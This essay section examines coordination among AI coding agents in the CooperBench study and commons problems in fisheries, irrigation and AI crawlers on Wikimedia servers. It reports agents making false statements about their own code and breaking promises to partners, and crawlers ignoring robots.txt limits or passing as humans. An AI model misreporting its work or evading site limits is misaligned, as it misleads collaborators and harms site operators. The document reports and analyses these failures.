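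### Programmers who talk and still fail

Agents sometimes fail to exchange things that they could easily send. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that exchange plenty of messages and still fail. Each of its 652 tasks gives two coding agents the same software project and asks each to add a different feature. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. Afterwards, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The agents share nothing that can be used up, though they often need to change the same lines of code. Each message uses one of the agent's 100 allowed actions, but the researchers saw no improvement when they raised that limit.

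A single GPT-5 agent adding both features succeeded on 315 of the tasks (48%), while two GPT-5 agents adding one feature each succeeded on 183 (28%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number fell from 307 with one agent to 168 with two. Both features have to work for a task to count, so some pairs fail because one agent can't write its own feature. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could do its own part alone. Agent pairs solved about three tasks in ten. Pairs of human programmers working under the same constraints solved about nine in ten, so the work can be divided successfully.

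The researchers also ran every task without messages. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts, where both agents change the same lines in different ways, in four of the five models. But they didn't increase the number of successful tasks.

This result depends on how the benchmark merges the agents' changes. If an ordinary merge fails, it tries keeping both agents' edits, then uses a small language model to resolve any remaining conflicts. The table shows the success rate before and after these repairs.

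| Model | Ordinary merge, silent | Ordinary merge, messages | After repairs, silent | After repairs, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6.9% | 6.8% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

With an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate by almost half. The software repairs removed that advantage because they fixed many of the same conflicts that messages prevented. The messages did not solve the harder problem that remained.

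The harder problem is agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to extend the same function in Jinja2, a tool for generating web pages. One was adding an option to ignore capitalization when grouping items, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. But they never confirmed one option's default setting with each other, and their combined code failed.

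Pairs that shared a plan in their first message had merge conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for those that didn't. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and asked fewer questions for each plan they shared. These are correlations, and a pair may ask more questions because it is already having problems.

On a sample of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline would be inevitable if each extra agent also brought a feature that had to work. In that case, if every feature had the same independent chance of working as in the pairs, success would have been about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, which is higher than the larger groups achieved.

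### Repeated, unanswered and false messages

Khatua and colleagues found three common faults in the messages. Agents repeated the same status updates, which used up actions. They left direct questions unanswered, including one asking which of two approaches the partner preferred. They also made false statements about their own code. One agent reported that it had added two settings, but the merged code contained only one and the tests failed. A language model identified these faults. It could record at most one per conversation, and only where it could quote clear evidence, so its counts probably miss many.

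The researchers read 50 failed attempts by hand and attributed only 26% to a failure to exchange information. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the other 42%, an agent had clearly explained its plans, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. Another way to send messages would do little to prevent failures of this last kind, because the partner had already received the plans.

The agents also couldn't check each other's claims, because they worked on separate copies. Janssen's players who could see only part of the token screen were in a similar position, and they kept their agreements less reliably. Khatua and colleagues suggest having agents paste the relevant code into their messages, so that a partner can check a promise instead of trusting it. Specific commitments, such as dividing a file by line number, were rare overall and largely absent from the failed attempts.

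### One silent agent in an office and on a lake

Yadav and colleagues always used ten copies of the same model, so they didn't test a single silent agent among nine helpful ones, but the rules of their task allow an estimate. If one agent never answers requests and the other nine play perfectly, the silent agent holds 10 of the 100 pieces, and about 35% of the others' new tasks need at least one piece that they can't get. Agents can't abandon tasks, so each of the nine eventually has two impossible ones and can do nothing more for itself. On average, each of their 18 task slots produces fewer than two finished tasks before it gets stuck, which makes about 33 finished tasks in total. The silent agent still receives answers from the others and can finish its usual 20. The group therefore completes about 53 tasks instead of 200, a loss of almost three-quarters.

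A silent fisher who takes 10 tons a month from the full lake need not harm the others. They can see the stock, and if they know how fast the fish breed, they can work out a safe catch without him. In the office task, by contrast, everyone depends on information that only another member has. Its large losses show that communication failure alone can do serious damage, but they can't be used to estimate how much of a commons collapse it explains.

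Late messages can also do more lasting harm on the lake than in the office. In the office, a late reply delays a task by a round or two, and the information is still there when the agent sends it. On the lake, a warning that arrives in the third month may be too late to save the fish.

Automating one side could help answer the question in a commons as well. On the lake, a program could announce the greedy fisher's real catch before the others choose theirs. If the group still overfished, his silence couldn't be the reason. In a separate set of runs, the fishers could say whatever they liked, and the program would set the other four's catches to the amounts that would preserve the stock if the messages were true. A collapse in those runs would mean that the messages were false or left out something important, or that the greedy fisher took more than the others could offset. Both versions call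 for caution because, as the o3-mini result suggests, agents may behave differently when a program takes over part of their job. The two-by-two design avoids this problem because the other four still speak and listen for themselves.

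## Field cases: fisheries, irrigation and shared computing

No one has randomly assigned the users of real fisheries or canals to communicate or not, so none of the cases below has a controlled comparison. They are useful because people in the field sometimes fix either overuse or failed communication and leave the other alone.

### Drawing lots at Alanya

In *Reflections on the commons*, the first chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) describes the inshore fishery at Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. About 100 fishers worked there, many of them in two- or three-person boats. In the early 1970s they fought, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets, and competition for those places raised their costs.

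Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a remedy. Each September, the fishers list all the usable sites, spaced so that a net at one doesn't block the fish heading for the next. All licensed fishers can draw lots for a starting site. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, which gives all the boats an equal chance at fish that migrate along the coast and back.

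The fishers enforce this themselves. A crew whose turn has come at a good site will be there early, so anyone who sneaks in will run into the people he is cheating. Ostrom contrasts this with an outside authority that makes mistakes. In her example, two herders earn 10 each if both limit their herds and nothing if neither does, while one who overgrazes alone earns 11. The authority fines overgrazers 2, but only 70% of its decisions are right, so it lets some overgrazers off and fines some herders who limited their herds. If one herder limits his herd, the other now earns 9.4 on average by doing the same and 9.6 by overgrazing. Both therefore overgraze and average −1.4 each, which is less than the zero they would earn by overgrazing without the authority.

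Alanya's rules don't limit the catch, but the number of sites limits how many crews can use them at once. *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, an entry in SES Library's collection of case studies, reports 37 boats for 34 sites in 1983 and 40 boats for 37 sites in 1985. Crews that drew blanks waited to rotate in and could fish with longlines in the meantime. The entry credits the system with reducing the fleet from 45 boats in the late 1970s, but also suggests that expulsions may have been the reason. Its contributors found no later data on the fishery. Alanya is good evidence that people can settle a conflict over fishing sites by talking, but there are no stock figures to show whether the agreement preserved any fish.

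### Too much fishing, or fishing in the wrong place

*Rules, Games, and Common-Pool Resources* (Ostrom, Gardner and Walker, 1994) distinguishes overharvesting, in which each user's extra effort reduces what everyone else gets for theirs, from assignment problems, in which users crowd into the best places or times. Assignment problems can arise even when the resource could easily support all its users. Alanya solved its assignment problem but did not address the total harvest.

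Suppose two boats can choose between a site that yields 10 tons a day and one that yields 6. If both go to the better site, they get 5 tons each. They can fix this coordination failure by talking and agreeing to draw lots for the better site. The loser has reason to accept the result, since it catches 6 tons at the other site instead of 5, and the total daily catch rises from 10 tons to 16.

If the poorer site yields only 4 tons, the assignment problem becomes a social dilemma, because the loser does better by joining the other boat at the good site, although the two boats would land 14 tons between them if they separated. Kaivanto (2018) argues more generally that a lottery doesn't enforce itself when sites differ greatly, unless the community adds something else. At Alanya, the daily rotation probably helps, because a crew with a poor site knows it will get a turn at a good one.

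Solving the assignment problem can also make depletion worse. If the stock in this example can sustain a catch of only 12 tons a day, the two boats exceed that limit when they stop quarreling and cooperate, because their combined daily catch rises from 10 tons to 16.

### Taking turns on a canal

The best place on an irrigation canal is upstream. Acheson (2011) lists irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines among Ostrom's examples of lasting success, and systems in Sri Lanka among the failures. In Valencia, one of the Spanish cases in Ostrom's book, farmers along a canal take water in a fixed order when the river is low. Each may take as much as his crops need without wasting any, and a farmer who misses his turn has to wait for the next round. As at Alanya, the rule sets the order of use but not a fixed amount.

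Taking turns also makes cheating easy to see. A farmer near the end of his turn would like to keep the water longer, and the next farmer would like to start early, but each is there to watch the other.

A disruptive farmer upstream does a different kind of harm from a greedy fisher. The other fishers on the five-fisher lake can protect the stock by cutting their own catches, but farmers at the tail of a canal can't make up for what he takes because they draw water only after him. Water taken from a river today generally doesn't reduce next month's rain, so he can ruin his neighbors' crops without destroying the resource. Talk can help only if he has a reason to keep to his turn, such as needing his neighbors' labor to clean and repair the canal. In the laboratory, the last people in line contributed more once the group could talk.

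### The cod off Newfoundland

Kaivanto notes that fishing communities on the Newfoundland coast also allocated sites by lottery. The cod stock off that coast collapsed anyway. By 1993, six Canadian cod populations had fallen so low that the authorities stopped the fishing.

The people involved could talk to one another and had heard the argument about overuse, but discussions about shares can divide a catch without limiting it. In 1980 Canada's fisheries minister, Roméo LeBlanc, warned a fishermen's meeting that if everybody fished as he wanted, "you end up destroying your neighbour and yourself." But a witness with long involvement in the fishery told a Canadian House of Commons committee that the meetings of the 1980s were mostly about how to get a bigger share, and much less about the state of the stock and how to restore it.

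One rival explanation was that too few young cod were growing up to join the fishery. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997) studied the generations of cod that should have made up most of the breeding fish when the stocks collapsed. They found no sign that fewer young fish had joined the fishery than in earlier years, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. This points to deaths among older fish, and fishing is the most likely cause, although the result doesn't prove it.

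Miscalculation very likely contributed to the collapse of northern cod. Managers can set a catch limit only from an estimate of the stock, and a common account is that they overestimated the stock because they relied too heavily on commercial catch rates. Suppose the cod gather in ten schools and a boat can always find one. The boat lands as much in a day when two schools are left as when there were ten, so its catch rate looks healthy until the cod are almost gone. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, set out to test this account, and cautioned that people had drawn lessons from the collapse without checking all of them against the data.

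Overestimating the stock does damage even if everyone obeys the limit. If the managers of the five-fisher lake always overestimate the stock by a third and allow the fishers to take half of that estimate, the fishers take two-thirds of the real stock. The remaining third doubles to two-thirds, so the lake loses a third of its fish every month.

Sources disagree about whether the error lay in the science or in how officials used it. An independent panel, reporting in 1990, blamed weak fisheries science. Judith Chisholm, in a paper on the collapse, argues that politicians and policymakers manipulated that weak science to serve social and economic goals. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* documents nonscientific influences on what the public heard about Atlantic cod. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice*, recalls that in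 1992 tenuous theories about the collapse seemed to make officials less enthusiastic about research on overfishing.

If officials distorted what scientists knew, communication failed between the people who measured the stock and the people who set the limit, even while everyone discussed shares of the catch. If the scientists' own estimate was wrong, reporting it more clearly wouldn't have helped.

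Models can be used to explore what might have happened if the authorities had had a correct estimate of the cod stock in the 1980s. *High cod catches could have been sustained in Eastern Canada for decades*, a report on Phys.org, describes one fitted to more than 500 years of catch data. In the model, high catches could have continued if the authorities had let the stock rebuild in the 1980s. Such results depend on the model used. In The Independent's *How Many Fish Are in the Sea?*, two scientists apply a different model to the data that the fisheries department used and get a different answer about the same cod.

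### Crawlers on shared servers

A website's servers are also a commons if anyone can use them, because handling one request leaves less capacity for others. Unlike a fish stock, this capacity recovers as soon as the requests stop. Overuse therefore causes temporary slowdowns and outages, but the operator can't recover the money and staff time it uses up.

The heaviest users are often crawlers, programs that automatically fetch large numbers of pages, in many cases to collect training data for AI models. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that used the most resources.

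The gap arises because Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centers near its readers. People tend to want the same pages, while crawlers also fetch obscure ones that must come from a central data center. If both percentages cover the same traffic, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

Steady crawler traffic also leaves less capacity for surges. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's connections were full for about an hour. Mueller and colleagues say that the site should have handled the surge easily.

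Crawlers have continued to put pressure on Wikimedia. Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) reports that in March it was blocking or slowing about a quarter of all automated requests, up to billions a day, because they came from crawlers that broke its rules. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia accused OpenAI's AI agents of millions of requests to its platforms* (2026, in Ukrainian), the foundation in October attributed millions of automated requests to OpenAI's agents and said they may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that smaller sites are struggling too, including many open-source projects for which lawsuits aren't practical.

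### A limit that crawlers can ignore

Site owners state their limits in a file named robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers may fetch and sometimes how long they should wait between requests. The file is cheap talk in the sense that it can't stop a crawler that ignores it.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested how well crawlers comply with robots.txt by using four versions of the file on one busy university site for two weeks each. The first allowed nearly everything and served as a baseline. The second specified a 30-second wait between pages, the third allowed most bots into only one section, and the fourth disallowed every page for most bots. The table gives the share of each bot's behavior that complied.

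| Bot | Operator | Promises to obey | 30-second wait | One section only | No pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Average of all bots | – | – | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

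Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. The averages fit this, but GPTBot and ClaudeBot complied fully with the strictest rule and only partly with the mildest. The compliance scores for the three rules also measure different things. A bot that visits rarely will meet the 30-second wait by default, and many bots already met it before the rule was introduced. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites other research in which the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt.

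A site owner can't judge how much damage a bot does from a low score. Applebot and Bytespider both scored low under the full ban, but over 40 days on the university's 36 sites, Applebot made about 118,000 visits and Bytespider made 561.

A fisher on the lake can lie about his plans and still take only his share, but a crawler ignores the limit by requesting a page, which also uses up the server's capacity. The site's logs therefore can't separate the harm caused by a failed signal from the harm caused by overuse, though they do show whether a bot fetched the file that states the limit. During the full ban, 15 of 47 bots never fetched it, so the limit never reached them unless they had an older copy. Others read it and kept crawling. The first group looks more like failed communication, but because every crawler's operator can find out where the file is, not looking for it is a choice.

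Operators can also disguise their crawlers. Petrillo and Müller note in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that anyone can claim to be a particular company's bot, so limits meant for that company's bot may also affect others. In May and June 2025, Wikimedia found many bots built to pass as people, according to heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*. Wikimedia's newer rules set higher limits for users who identify themselves more reliably, which gives honest operators a reason to identify their crawlers.

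Petrillo and Müller describe all three causes of overuse. Some operators deliberately get around limits. Several teams at one large company may each download the same data because they don't know about one another, which is a coordination failure. Newcomers often don't understand the burden their use creates.

Some operators may also have had no better option than scraping. A member of the *Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, pointed out in a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape material that is available in bulk, probably because their operators want one tool that works on every site. Wikimedia could test whether bulk downloads reduce scraping by offering them for a random half of its media collections and comparing how heavily crawlers scrape each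 half.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) analyze who can act in such cases. Their framework, written for the Australian government, sorts deployments of AI agents by how much common governance they have. One organization may control every agent, as a researcher does in GovSim. Several organizations may share an environment under agreed rules, roughly as Alanya's fishers do. Or agents may meet on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge of them all. The framework is a selection of risks and remedies, so it can't show how often agents overload a shared service.

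Crawlers on the open web belong in the last group. A company can restrain its own crawler, but others can use the capacity this frees, as with Gordon's fishing boats. A site can block crawlers it recognizes, but it can't make their operators coordinate with one another. According to Reid and colleagues, the remedies for such settings lie increasingly in shared infrastructure and collective action. Their analysis excludes failures in which the people behind an agent break rules they have agreed to, such as when a company promises to obey robots.txt and then tells its crawler to ignore it.
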